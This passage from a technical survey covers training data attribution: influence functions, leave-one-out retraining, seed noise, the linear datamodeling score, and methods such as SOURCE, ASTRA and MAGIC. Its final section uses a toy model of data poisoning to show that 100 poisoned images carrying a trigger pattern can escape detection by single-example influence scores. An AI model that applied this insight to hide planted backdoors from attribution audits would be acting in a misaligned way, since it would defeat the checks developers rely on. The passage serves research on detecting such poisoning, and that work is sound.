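Bae and colleagues reply that most uses of influence functions do not require exact leave-one-out effects, and they test this on mislabelled data. They took a tenth of MNIST and assigned random labels to 10% of the training images, chosen at random. They ranked the images by self-influence, which is how much removing an image from training changes the loss on that image.

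Self-influence tends to be high for a mislabelled image because the network can't learn that label for it from the other images. If a 7 labelled as a 2 loses its weight in the training loss, training on the rest of the data moves the network back towards classifying it as a 7. Removing the weight from a correctly labelled 7 has less effect because the network still learns to recognise 7s from thousands of other images.

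More than 80% of the mislabelled images were among the 20% of images with the highest self-influence under the PBRF. A random 20% of images would contain about 20% of the mislabelled ones. Influence scores, which take much less computation than the PBRF, worked similarly well.

So an influence score can be useful for cleaning data without predicting the result of retraining. But the experiment is weak evidence that the PBRF is a better target than the LOO effect, because it did not include a ranking by actual retraining. Its only other baseline was random inspection. Mislabelled images often have a high training loss, so sorting by loss might also have found many of them.

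### Recovering removed data from language models

Sindlinger and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether influence scores can show where a language model learned something, which is closer to what users ask. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and removed every training sentence in which their filters detected it. They trained one GPT-2-type model on the full data and another on the filtered data. If only the first model had learned the property, they checked whether its influence scores picked out the removed sentences.

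The two models in this test train from scratch with the same initial weights, so comparing them shows what a model fails to learn when it never sees the data. The test measures neither the PBRF nor the leave-one-out effect of any single sentence.

The grammatical tests covered four patterns. The first was which quantifiers can follow "there", as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". The second was agreement between a reflexive pronoun and its subject, as in "The boy hurt himself". The third was restrictions on word order in questions (wh-island effects), and the fourth was words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative context (negative polarity items). Each model trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A model passed a test item if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

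Filtering usually had a clear effect in the larger models. At 5.6 billion tokens, it lowered accuracy on negative polarity items from 86% to 54%, and on wh-islands from 58.7% to 44.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The quantifier pattern was easy to learn even from filtered data, except in the smallest models, where accuracy fell from 91.7% to 68.5% with 68 million tokens.

Removing facts had much less effect. The evaluation covered only facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together at least ten times in the training data. Accuracy on these facts fell from 18.8% to 15.1% for a model trained on openly licensed text, and from 20.5% to 17.3% for one trained on Wikipedia.

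They then scored a sample of about five million training sentences with three methods. GradSim compares gradients without curvature correction, TrackStar uses a matrix estimated from the gradients themselves, and K-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix. All three used compressed gradients scaled to the same length. To isolate the property, the researchers subtracted each training sentence's score for the incorrect test sentence from its score for the correct one, and examined the ten highest-ranked.

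The table shows the largest share of those ten sentences that came from the target data, using the best of the three methods.

| Property | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | Up to 86% |
| Wh-islands and negative polarity items | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | Up to 30% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | Up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Up to 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while GradSim was consistently the weakest. Correcting for curvature therefore added useful information, although K and Søgaard had found that scores without this correction were more stable between training runs.

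BM25, a standard keyword search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, found the reflexive sentences perfectly, whereas the best influence method found only 30%. Reflexives are easy for BM25 because the correct sentence contains a word such as "himself" that the removed sentences also contain. BM25 equalled the best influence method on wh-islands and did worse on the other properties.

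The scores also benefited from a comparison with an incorrect sentence, which users normally don't have. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave fairly similar results for quantifiers, wh-islands and facts, but did not work well enough for reflexives and negative polarity items.

A highly ranked sentence from outside the target data may not be a mistake, because many such sentences contained part of the pattern. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. It is unclear whether the single mentions helped. When the entity was rare, the filter removed them along with the joint mentions, so we can't tell from the retrained model which kind mattered.

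*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai et al., 2026) tests this more directly on 15 grammatical patterns. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, who describe it as concurrent work, the study used influence functions to select sentences that did not contain the pattern being tested. Removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number at random. In this case, influence scores identified a group of examples that mattered for retraining, even though their relevance was not obvious.

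These results suggest that, for users' questions, influence scores can often point to the kind of data a model learned from, including data that matters when training starts from scratch. The results do not show that an individual sentence's score predicts its effect, or that a low-scoring sentence was unimportant. The models were also small, and the researchers trained only one pair for each comparison.

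Having only one pair of models matters most for the facts. In the openly licensed data, the full model correctly answered 52 facts that the filtered model did not. But accuracy on the 601 facts fell by only 3.7 percentage points, or about 22 facts, so the filtered model must have correctly answered about 30 that the full model did not. For Wikipedia, 261 facts were lost and about 158 gained. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to interference between facts. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw makes the model less likely to give Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic. Ordinary variation between training runs could also produce gains like these. It would produce losses too, and no attribution method could trace those losses to the removed sentences.

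## Random variation in the retraining benchmark

Two networks trained on the same data usually give slightly different outputs, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both. If changing the seed affects the outputs more than removing one example does, retraining once mostly measures the effect of the seed. Even a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out (LOO) effect would then correlate poorly with the benchmark.

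### The expected leave-one-out effect

Suppose the loss on a test example has a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, and removing one training example raises the average loss by 0.001. Two runs with different seeds typically differ by about 0.07 (√2 × 0.05), which is 70 times the effect. Averaging R runs with the example and R runs without it reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.05 × √(2/R). When R is 5,000, the standard error is still 0.001, as large as the effect.

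The averages define a target that does not depend on any one seed. Write θ(D, ξ) for the weights that result from training on dataset D with seed ξ, and D∖z for the dataset without z. The expected LOO effect of z is

E[L(z_test, θ(D∖z, ξ))] − E[L(z_test, θ(D, ξ))],

where E is the average over seeds. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call the same quantity, with the opposite sign, the mean influence.

The expected effect describes a training procedure rather than a particular network. A developer deciding whether to collect more data like z would want this average. Someone who wants to know why a deployed model gave a certain answer has only one set of weights, and may care less about what other seeds would have produced. But even when the original model is fixed, the model retrained without z is still random, as Nguyen and colleagues point out.

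Averaging over seeds can also hide an effect of removing data. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between seeds. They also ranked random groups of training data by their effect on the mean output and on its variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% for a network trained on concrete data and 11% for one trained on MNIST, about what chance would give.

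### How consistent single-example effects are

Nguyen and colleagues measured how leave-one-out (LOO) effects vary between training runs. They used 150 training images and 900 test images from three classes of MNIST, and 500 training images and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. With so few images, they could measure the effect of every training image on every test image, which gave 135,000 pairs for MNIST and 250,000 for CIFAR-10. They trained a two-layer convolutional network ten times with each training image and ten times without it, and kept the last five checkpoints of every run.

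For each pair, they tested whether the average effect differed from zero by more than the variation between runs would explain. A low p-value means the effect was consistent across runs. The table gives the average p-values for LOO effects, influence scores and the cosine similarity between gradients.

| Data | What varied between runs | LOO effect | Influence score | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
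| MNIST, three classes | Initial weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, three classes | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initial weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.236 |

Initial weights were the larger source of noise. On MNIST, nearly every training image had a consistent effect when the initial weights stayed fixed, but most of that consistency disappeared when they varied. Each image had 1/150 of the weight in the training loss, 400 times its weight in the full dataset of 60,000, which made its effect easier to detect.

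The p-values measure noise only roughly. If removing an image had no effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, but the average for CIFAR-10 was 0.692. This is probably because each run without an image shared its initial weights with a run that included it. The test compares the difference between these two runs with the spread across unrelated runs, which can be much larger.

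The noise also grew with model complexity. With the initial weights fixed, the average p-value for LOO effects on MNIST rose from 0.025 for the two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer one and 0.786 for a vision transformer. The number of trainable weights can't explain the transformer's higher p-value, because the researchers trained only small added layers (adapters), which gave it slightly fewer trainable weights than the three-layer network.

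Nguyen and colleagues then averaged both the LOO effects and the influence scores over the runs. For the two-layer network on MNIST with varied initial weights, the averages did not correlate. This is weak evidence against influence functions. Averaging should have helped if noise were the only problem, but the averages came from only ten independent runs and the LOO effects were still noisy. The influence scores did correlate considerably with the effect of one additional training step on the example, which fits the view that they describe a small local change to an existing network.

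A minority of pairs had consistent effects in most of the experiments. Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating attribution methods on these pairs and trusting the scores only for them. But the influence scores alone don't reliably identify these pairs, so they are difficult to find without retraining. The spread of the scores across runs correlated with the spread of the LOO effects, but the p-values of the scores did not correlate with those of the LOO effects.

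### Flaws in the validation procedure

Epifano and colleagues argue that the way researchers validate influence functions may cause the apparent fragility. Besides objecting to warm starts, they point out that one example contributes very little to the training loss in a large dataset. Removing a flower from Iris takes away 1/150 of the loss, while removing an image from MNIST takes away 1/60,000. They suggest that a first-order estimate may be too coarse to predict such a small change, and recommend using second-order estimates or removing groups of examples.

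As the number of training examples N grows, the effect of removing one example shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the error of the first-order estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N². The estimate therefore becomes more accurate relative to the effect. Seed noise does not shrink in the same way, so it makes up a growing share of the change measured by retraining. Removing groups of examples helps because it makes the effect larger relative to the noise.

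Their criticism of Spearman correlation can't explain the low correlations either. They show two networks, one trained on Iris and one on MNIST, each with a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 between the estimated and actual changes in loss. The estimates match the actual changes apart from their scale for the Iris network, but differ considerably for the MNIST network. In this example, Spearman correlation makes the influence scores look better than they are.

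Epifano and colleagues go too far when they conclude from these flaws that there is no evidence that influence functions give inaccurate explanations. An unreliable benchmark can make an accurate estimate look wrong, but whether it does depends on how large the noise is compared with the effect. They did not measure that ratio, and they acknowledge that they could not determine where or why the validation procedure fails.

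### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) makes the effect larger by removing many examples at once, usually half of the training set, and reduces the noise by averaging over seeds. For a random subset S of the training data, let F(S) be the expected output on a test example, estimated by averaging the outputs of R models retrained on S. Let G(S) be the predicted output, which is the sum of the influence scores of the examples in S. If the output is a loss, G(S) is the negative of this sum, because a positive score means that the example lowers the loss. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between G(S) and the estimate of F(S) across subsets, averaged over test examples.

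The LDS is closely related to tests that remove a single example. Halving the dataset changes each example's weight in the average loss from 1/N to either 2/N or zero. Every example therefore gains or loses 1/N, the same amount that it loses in a single removal. If the effects of these changes add up, then without seed noise the Pearson version of the LDS equals the correlation between scores and LOO effects across individual examples. Errors in the individual scores don't cancel out in the sum, because the effects add up in the same way. Large subsets help because their total effect is much larger relative to the noise.

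In practice the effects don't add up exactly, since removing half the data is a large change. A high LDS is therefore only indirect evidence that the scores predict the effect of removing a single example.

### How noise lowers a correlation

Even the LDS has some seed noise, because R is finite. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate how much this lowers the score. Write the average output of R retrained models as

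f̄(S) = F(S) + (1/R) Σᵣ εᵣ(S),

where each error εᵣ comes from one seed and averages zero. Let σ_F² be the variance of F(S) across subsets, which is the signal, and σ_ε² the variance of the errors. The noise-to-signal ratio is κ = σ_ε²/σ_F².

If the retraining seeds are independent of the scores, the noise does not change the covariance between predictions and outputs:

Cov(G, f̄) = Cov(G, F).

It does increase the variance of the outputs:

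Var(f̄) = σ_F² + σ_ε²/R = σ_F² (1 + κ/R).

A Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + κ/R).

Statisticians call this effect attenuation. Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named, described it in 1904.

Vary and colleagues estimated κ for three tasks, using subsets that each contained half of the training data. They trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 40 seeds for each of 300 subsets, or 12,000 times in total. They also fine-tuned BERT 8,000 times on QNLI, a dataset of questions paired with sentences that may answer them, and GPT-2 8,000 times on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives the median κ over test examples and the correlation that a perfect predictor would achieve.

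| Task | κ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT on QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

For CIFAR-10, the result is 1/√(1 + 3.43) = 0.48 with one seed and 1/√(1 + 3.43/5) = 0.77 with five, a common choice. If predictions and outputs are jointly Gaussian, the corresponding Spearman correlations are slightly lower, at about 0.46 and 0.75. Published scores for CIFAR-10 can therefore considerably understate a method's accuracy.

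The two language tasks are much less noisy, probably because every run starts from the same pretrained model. The ResNet starts from random weights each time, and Nguyen and colleagues found that initial weights contribute more noise than batch order. Retraining with one seed may therefore be an adequate benchmark for a fine-tuned language model but a misleading one for an image classifier trained from scratch.

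The formula also shows how much of a low correlation noise can explain. If a method has an observed correlation of 0.40 on CIFAR-10 with five seeds, its true correlation is about 0.52. If the observed correlation is 0.10, the true one is only about 0.13, so most of the shortfall must come from the method.

Influence scores are also noisy, because they depend on the network used to compute them. Averaging the scores over E networks leaves a second factor of approximately √(1 + c/E), where c is the noise-to-signal ratio of the scores. Noise in retraining makes an accurate score look inaccurate, whereas noise in the scores makes them worse predictors of the expected effect, and a user who computes them from a single network cannot average that noise out.

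### Correcting for the noise

Averaging over more seeds reduces attenuation, but with a fixed number of training runs it leaves fewer subsets for estimating the correlation. Vary and colleagues instead train at least two models on each subset so that they can estimate the noise and subtract it. The variance between models trained on the same subset, averaged over all subsets, estimates σ_ε². They subtract σ_ε²/R from the variance of the averaged outputs to estimate σ_F², then use that estimate in place of the inflated variance when computing the correlation.

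Suppose each subset has two seeds, the variance between seeds is 3.4, and the variance of the two-seed averages across subsets is 2.7. Noise accounts for 3.4/2 = 1.7 of the 2.7, leaving a signal variance of 1.0. If the observed correlation is 0.30, the corrected correlation is 0.30 × √(2.7/1.0) = 0.49.

For CIFAR-10, correcting results from two seeds left much less bias than averaging over 20 seeds without a correction. Vary and colleagues prove that the error with the correction shrinks at least as fast as the inverse square root of the total number of training runs, while their bound for plain averaging shrinks only with the inverse cube root. If both bounds are tight, reducing the error to a tenth would take about 100 times as many runs with the correction and about 1,000 times as many without it.

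They also correct a smaller bias in the Spearman correlation, which tends to be too close to zero when computed from few subsets. This bias matters when there are very few subsets, but for 40 removals and a true correlation of 0.5 it is only about 0.01, so it can't explain the low correlations that Basu and colleagues found.

The correction recovers the overall correlation but not the effect of any particular subset. It also becomes unreliable when the noise is far larger than the signal, because σ_F² is then a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. Vary and colleagues limited the subtraction in their experiments so that at least a quarter of the observed variance remained. This limit prevents the correction from fully removing the attenuation when κ/R is more than 3.

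### From half the dataset to one example

The three values of κ are for subsets with half of the data, and removing a single example produces a much smaller signal. If the effects of changing each example's weight add up, the variance of F(S) across random halves is about N times the variance of the LOO effects across individual examples. With the same seed noise, κ for single removals is then about N times as large.

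For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, this gives a κ of about 170,000. With one seed per removal, a perfect predictor of single removals would have a correlation of only 0.002 with the retraining results. Raising the correlation to 0.5 would take about 57,000 seeds for each removed image. For WikiText-2, which Vary and colleagues divided into 4,656 training passages, κ would be about 1,800, and a correlation of 0.5 would take about 600 seeds per removed passage.

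These are rough estimates for randomly chosen examples and independent seeds. Experimenters can lower κ by removing examples with unusually large effects. If the effects of the chosen examples vary ten times as widely, κ falls by a factor of 100. They can also use the same seed for the runs with and without an example, which cancels some of the noise. Some remains because, as Schioppa and colleagues found, two runs drift apart even when they use the same batches and differ only in the weight of a few examples.

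K and Søgaard's experiment gives a more direct estimate of κ for a small network. Two single-seed measurements of the same effects should correlate at 1/(1 + κ). Their LOO effects for 1,000 MNIST images correlated at 0.04 between runs with different initial weights, which implies a κ of about 24. At that level of noise, retraining effects would have to be averaged over about 100 seeds for a perfect predictor to correlate with them at 0.9.

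Differences in noise may also explain why the same method can fail one benchmark and do reasonably well on another. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) used their *dattri* library to compare nine attribution methods on several neural networks. None beat random scores at predicting the effect of removing a single example, but six did on the LDS, including influence functions computed with conjugate gradient and with LiSSA. For logistic regression, all nine beat random scores on both tests. The six methods probably captured something about individual examples in neural networks, since their summed scores predicted the outputs for large subsets better than random scores did.

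### Averaging single removals over hundreds of seeds

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested whether averaging over seeds would reveal the effects of single removals. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units to predict concrete strength, removed training examples one at a time, and recorded the output for one test example. The outputs varied so much between seeds that the correlation between predicted and actual results was close to zero for individual runs. The average outputs differed only slightly from one removal to another, but the correlation between the predicted and actual averages approached 90% as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds.

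They describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy", and the evidence supports that description for this network. They also chose the seeds for the original and retrained models independently, so the agreement did not depend on matching seeds between the two sets of runs.

However, the predictions came from unrolled differentiation, not influence functions. The result therefore shows that single removals have predictable effects in this network, but it doesn't directly show that influence functions can predict them.

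There is some indirect evidence that they can. The same researchers found that predictions from the two methods had a correlation of about 90% late in training on the concrete data, as their convergence theorem would suggest. If both correlations applied to the same network and the same removals, the correlation between influence functions and the average LOO effects would have to be at least

0.9 × 0.9 − (1 − 0.9²) = 0.62.

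This is a lower limit, and the actual correlation could be much higher. But the two figures come from separate experiments, and the retraining test used only one test example and a small regression network.

In tests by Wei and colleagues, however, influence scores predicted the effects of further training poorly for ResNet-9 and BERT, even after averaging over 100 batch orders. Noise from batch order therefore seems unlikely to explain all of the disagreement in those networks.

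The same caution applies to the warm-start tests that Basu and colleagues ran. Their retrained networks all started from the same trained weights, so random initial weights could not have added noise to the comparison, but batch order and drift could have. Because κ for a short warm start may be very different from κ for training from scratch, the values that Vary and colleagues measured can't be used to correct the correlations from the warm-start tests.

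### A test on GPT-2

A larger test of single removals used influence functions themselves. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 1,024 passages from Wikipedia. They picked 50 of the passages at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out a different one of the chosen passages, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

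To reduce noise, the researchers gave runs with the same seed the same initial weights and batch order. Removing a passage shortened its batch from eight passages to seven without moving the others. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and used deterministic computation. They then averaged the measured effects and the influence scores over the 50 seeds.

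Li and colleagues tested two approximations to the damped Gauss-Newton influence score. LoGRA, by Choe and colleagues, projects gradients into fewer dimensions to save memory. LoRIF compresses the projected gradients further, which makes it practical to keep more dimensions. For each of 487 test passages, they computed the Spearman correlation between scores and effects across the 50 removals. The correlation averaged 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA.

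These results show that influence functions can predict some of how removing a single training example affects a transformer, even when the examples are not selected for high scores. Basu and colleagues had tested only the highest-scored examples, whose effects should be easier to detect. The correlation is still far from 1, but it does not directly measure the error in influence functions, because some noise remains after averaging over 50 seeds and compressing the gradients adds error.

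A rough calculation suggests that the remaining noise could be substantial. If κ for half-size subsets were 0.39, as for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, it would be about 400 for single removals from 1,024 passages. With 50 independent seeds, even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only 1/√(1 + 400/50) = 0.33. The observed correlation was higher, so sharing seeds between runs probably removed some of the noise. The data and training settings also differed, so we can't tell from this calculation how high the correlation would be without noise.

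The reported 95% interval for LoRIF, 0.38 to 0.41, accounts only for variation in the choice of test passages. All 487 correlations used the same 50 removed passages and the same training runs, so a different selection of 50 could move the mean outside this interval. The training set was also very small, with each passage carrying about a thousandth of the total weight.

Li and colleagues also removed groups from a much larger training set of 232,585 passages. For each of ten test passages, they removed the 128 training passages with the highest LoRIF scores and retrained with three seeds. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error that is lower for better models, rose by 0.87 on average. Removing the 128 passages with the lowest scores instead reduced it by 0.07. Each group made up only about 0.06% of the data, but removing the highest-scored groups had an effect large enough to measure with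 three seeds.

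## Errors that remain when the benchmark is averaged

When researchers test several estimators on the same retrained models, noise in the retraining lowers every estimator's correlation by about the same factor, so it can't explain why one estimator scores higher than another. If noise were the only problem, all reasonable estimators would have about the same correlation, and averaging over enough seeds would bring it close to 1.

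In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared eight methods on a fully connected network trained on a tenth of FashionMNIST. They retrained the network on 100 random halves of the data, with ten seeds for each half. The table gives the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for six of the methods, with attribution scores from one network and from ten. The influence scores use the EK-FAC approximation. Hydra follows the whole training run but ignores curvature. SOURCE is the method the paper proposes.

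| Method | One network | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence scores | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, faster version | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The methods' scores differ widely, and none is close to 1. Retraining noise explains little of the shortfall. Even if the noise-to-signal ratio κ were as high as the 3.43 that Vary and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10, a perfect predictor would score 0.86 with ten seeds. Correcting for this noise would raise the result for influence scores from 0.45 to only 0.52.

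Noise in the attribution scores matters more, since averaging over ten networks raised the LDS of influence scores by half. Extrapolating from one and ten networks to an unlimited number gives an LDS of about 0.48 for influence scores and 0.54 for SOURCE. More than half of SOURCE's advantage with a single network would disappear with enough averaging, which suggests that the advantage comes partly from SOURCE's scores being less noisy.

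### A more accurate inverse

EK-FAC assumes a simple structure for the curvature matrix, and no amount of extra computation removes the resulting error. ASTRA, the solver mentioned earlier, uses EK-FAC only as a starting point. Let v be the test gradient, P the EK-FAC matrix and t the current estimate of (G + λI)⁻¹v. Each step replaces t with

t − α (P + λI)⁻¹ [(G + λI)t − v],

where α is the step size. The bracket is zero only when t is the correct answer, so errors in P affect how fast the solver converges but not where it ends up. For example, suppose that the true curvature in some direction is 0.1, EK-FAC puts it at 0.4, and the damping is 0.1. For a gradient of 1, EK-FAC gives 1/0.5 = 2, but the correct answer is 1/0.2 = 5. With α = 1, ASTRA moves from 2 to 3.2, then to 3.92, and eventually to 5.

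Wang, Nguyen and colleagues compared influence scores from the two methods at the same damping, so any difference in LDS comes from the quality of the inverse. They used seven tasks, with 10 to 100 seeds for each random half of the data. ASTRA raised the LDS on almost all the tasks, to around 0.5 in many cases, and often to 0.6 after averaging the scores over several networks.

The gain was largest for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. If the 0.25 is for a single network, some of this gain comes from averaging. For convolutional layers, EK-FAC also assumes that derivatives at different positions in the image are uncorrelated and that their statistics are the same at every position. On FashionMNIST, ASTRA's benefit appeared mainly after averaging, so Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that randomness in training was the main obstacle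 there.

These gains are compatible with the tiny solver errors that Bae, Ng and colleagues reported in 2022. Those errors were for LiSSA, which doesn't assume any structure for the matrix, and they were distances between outputs. Hong and colleagues broke down the effect of each curvature approximation and found that a small error in the matrix can lower the LDS considerably.

### Training history in segments

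An influence score depends only on the final weights. Unrolled differentiation accounts for every training step, but storing all the intermediate weights takes too much memory for a large network. SOURCE is a compromise that divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and average curvature as constant within each one.

Consider a direction with curvature σ and a segment of K steps at learning rate η. If the example's gradient in that direction is g, the segment's contribution to the shift in the weights, leaving out the factor 1/N, is

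g (1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ.

Each later segment multiplies this contribution by exp(−ηKσ), because further training on the other examples partly undoes the shift.

Suppose training has two segments, each with ηK = 10, and an example's gradient is 1 in the first segment and 0 in the second because the network has fitted it perfectly by then. The influence function score is zero because the final gradient is zero. SOURCE gives almost the same answer in a direction with curvature 1, where the first segment contributes 1 and the second reduces it to 0.00005. But in a direction with curvature 0.01, the first segment contributes 9.5, and 8.6 of that remains after the second. SOURCE can therefore give a large score to an example that the network has already fitted, if the example moved the weights in flat directions.

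With one segment, SOURCE is approximately an influence score with damping 1/(ηK), so the length of training determines the damping and the analyst doesn't have to choose it.

Bae, Lin and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments, which takes about six times as much computation as influence scores. The faster version averages the weights within each segment and takes about three times as much. With a single network, SOURCE had the highest LDS of the methods tested on regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling. With ten networks, it was highest on every task except ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where the error in EK-FAC that ASTRA corrects is particularly large.

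The comparison probably overstates the value of training history, because the two methods used very different damping. The influence scores used damping of only 10⁻⁸. In the ASTRA experiments, the damping implied by SOURCE for a similar FashionMNIST network was 0.0052, about 500,000 times as much. More damping alone might have improved the influence scores. Bae, Lin and colleagues found that SOURCE was effective even with one segment, a version close to a damped influence score, though more segments usually helped. Hydra's low LDS also shows that training history helps little without curvature.

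### Unconverged models

Training history should matter most when a network stops far from a minimum. Bae, Lin and colleagues tested this on the concrete and FashionMNIST data with 30% of the labels or target values randomised, training for only three epochs to avoid overfitting. SOURCE did best, and influence scores did worse than TracIn, though they had beaten it on the other tasks. SOURCE computed from a single network usually beat the other methods even when those used ten networks.

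Linear models are a cleaner test because their loss is convex. Bae, Lin and colleagues trained linear regression on the concrete data and logistic regression on medical data for three epochs, then compared SOURCE with influence scores. SOURCE had a higher LDS whatever share of the data they removed. The difference shrank with longer training, as one would expect if incomplete training caused it.

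They also solved both linear problems exactly, so training added no randomness. Influence scores then correlated highly with retraining, and the correlation rose as they removed fewer examples, down to one. In the neural networks, every method's correlation dropped sharply when they removed only one example. The linearisation error is smallest for single removals, so noise explains the drop better than a failure of the linear approximation does.

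Influence scores also don't account for separate stages of training. In another test, Bae, Lin and colleagues trained networks on one dataset and then on a second, and tried to predict the effect of removing examples from the first. To compute influence scores, they had to pool the two datasets, as if the final weights were optimal for both. SOURCE could treat each stage as a segment, and it again did well compared with the other methods.

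### One training run with fixed randomness

SOURCE still approximates the effect of training history. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates this effect exactly for one run. It fixes the initial parameters, the batch order and every other source of randomness, so that the final network depends only on the weight given to each training example. It then differentiates the test loss with respect to these example weights.

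The calculation works backwards from the end of training:

1. Compute the gradient of the test loss with respect to the final weights.
2. Go back one training step and record how much a small change in the weight of each example in that batch would have changed the test loss.
3. Convert the gradient into one with respect to the network's weights before that step, and repeat until the start of training.
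4. Add up each example's contributions over all the steps.

Storing the network's state at every training step would take too much memory. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, developed an algorithm that computes gradients through training while storing only about log T states for T training steps, in exchange for about T log T extra steps of computation. One backward pass gives a score for every training example, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that the same scores can predict the effect of removing any subset.

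Ilyas and Engstrom call the derivative of a training run's outcome the exact influence function. The classical influence function is instead the derivative of a minimum of the training loss.

The MAGIC experiments removed random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained with the same randomness. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for the existing methods, TRAK and influence scores with EK-FAC. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well, but the other methods' predictions were not of the right order of magnitude.

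The effect of removing data with one particular seed can differ from the average effect over seeds. Suppose that removing a group of examples raises the test loss by 0.03 with one seed and lowers it by 0.01 with another. The average effect is +0.01, but MAGIC applied to the first run should predict +0.03. Averaging MAGIC's predictions over many seeds would estimate the average effect.

Because the targets differ, the 0.25 doesn't show how well the existing methods predict average effects. An estimator that perfectly predicted the average effect could still correlate poorly with the effects in one run. For CIFAR-10, κ is 3.43 when half of the data is removed, and it would be about 100 times as large for random removals of 1%, because the signal is much weaker. With independent seeds, a perfect predictor of the average would then have a correlation of about 0.05 with single runs. Using the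 same seed for every subset cancels some of that variation, so the maximum correlation in this test should be higher, but Ilyas and Engstrom do not measure it.

The result does show that a linear approximation can work very well in a deep network. Adding up 500 derivatives predicted almost perfectly the effect of removing 500 images, or 1% of CIFAR-10. Linear extrapolation held here, although Schioppa and colleagues had argued that small changes to the loss make two training runs diverge until it fails. The predictions became less accurate as the share removed rose to 20%, which Ilyas and Engstrom attribute to curvature in how the outcome depends on the example weights.

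However, they chose training procedures whose outcomes vary smoothly with those weights. For the language models, for instance, they modified the optimiser to stop the gradients from growing out of control. The outcomes of many standard procedures don't vary smoothly, and a derivative then gives little information about the effect of removing an example. Another workaround is to treat the network as pretrained after its first few hundred steps, but the scores then exclude the effect of data used before that point.

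For each test example, MAGIC also takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. On CIFAR-10, EK-FAC and TRAK each need more than that for a single test example, but their total stays roughly constant as the number of test examples grows.

### Why single scores don't add up

All these estimators predict the effect of removing a group by adding up the scores of its members. The sum can be badly wrong even when each score is correct, because examples can be redundant.

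Suppose a model has one weight w, and training minimises the sum of a penalty, ½w², and the losses on two identical examples, each ½(w − 1)². With k copies of the example, the best weight is k/(k + 1), so w is 2/3 with both copies, 1/2 with one and 0 with neither. Removing one copy changes w by only −0.17, because the other still pulls w towards 1. Removing both changes it by −0.67, twice the sum of the two individual effects.

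When data is added, the sum of the individual effects is instead larger than the combined effect. If the training set starts with neither copy, adding one raises w by 0.5, so the sum for two is 1.0. But adding both raises w by only 0.67, because the second copy is mostly redundant. The table also includes the sums of the influence estimates and a case with 100 copies.

| Change | Actual effect on w | Sum of exact single effects | Sum of influence estimates |
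|---|---|---|---|
| Add two copies | +0.67 | +1.00 | +2.00 |
| Remove two copies | −0.67 | −0.33 | −0.22 |
| Remove 100 copies | −0.99 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The last row is a simple model of data poisoning, such as K and Søgaard's test with 100 poisoned images. If w is the network's response to the trigger pattern, removing any one poisoned image changes w by about 0.0001, while removing all 100 eliminates it. The influence estimate for one image is within 1% of the exact leave-one-out (LOO) effect, but someone looking for large LOO effects would miss the group. Improving the solver or the curvature matrix, or using more seeds, would not help.

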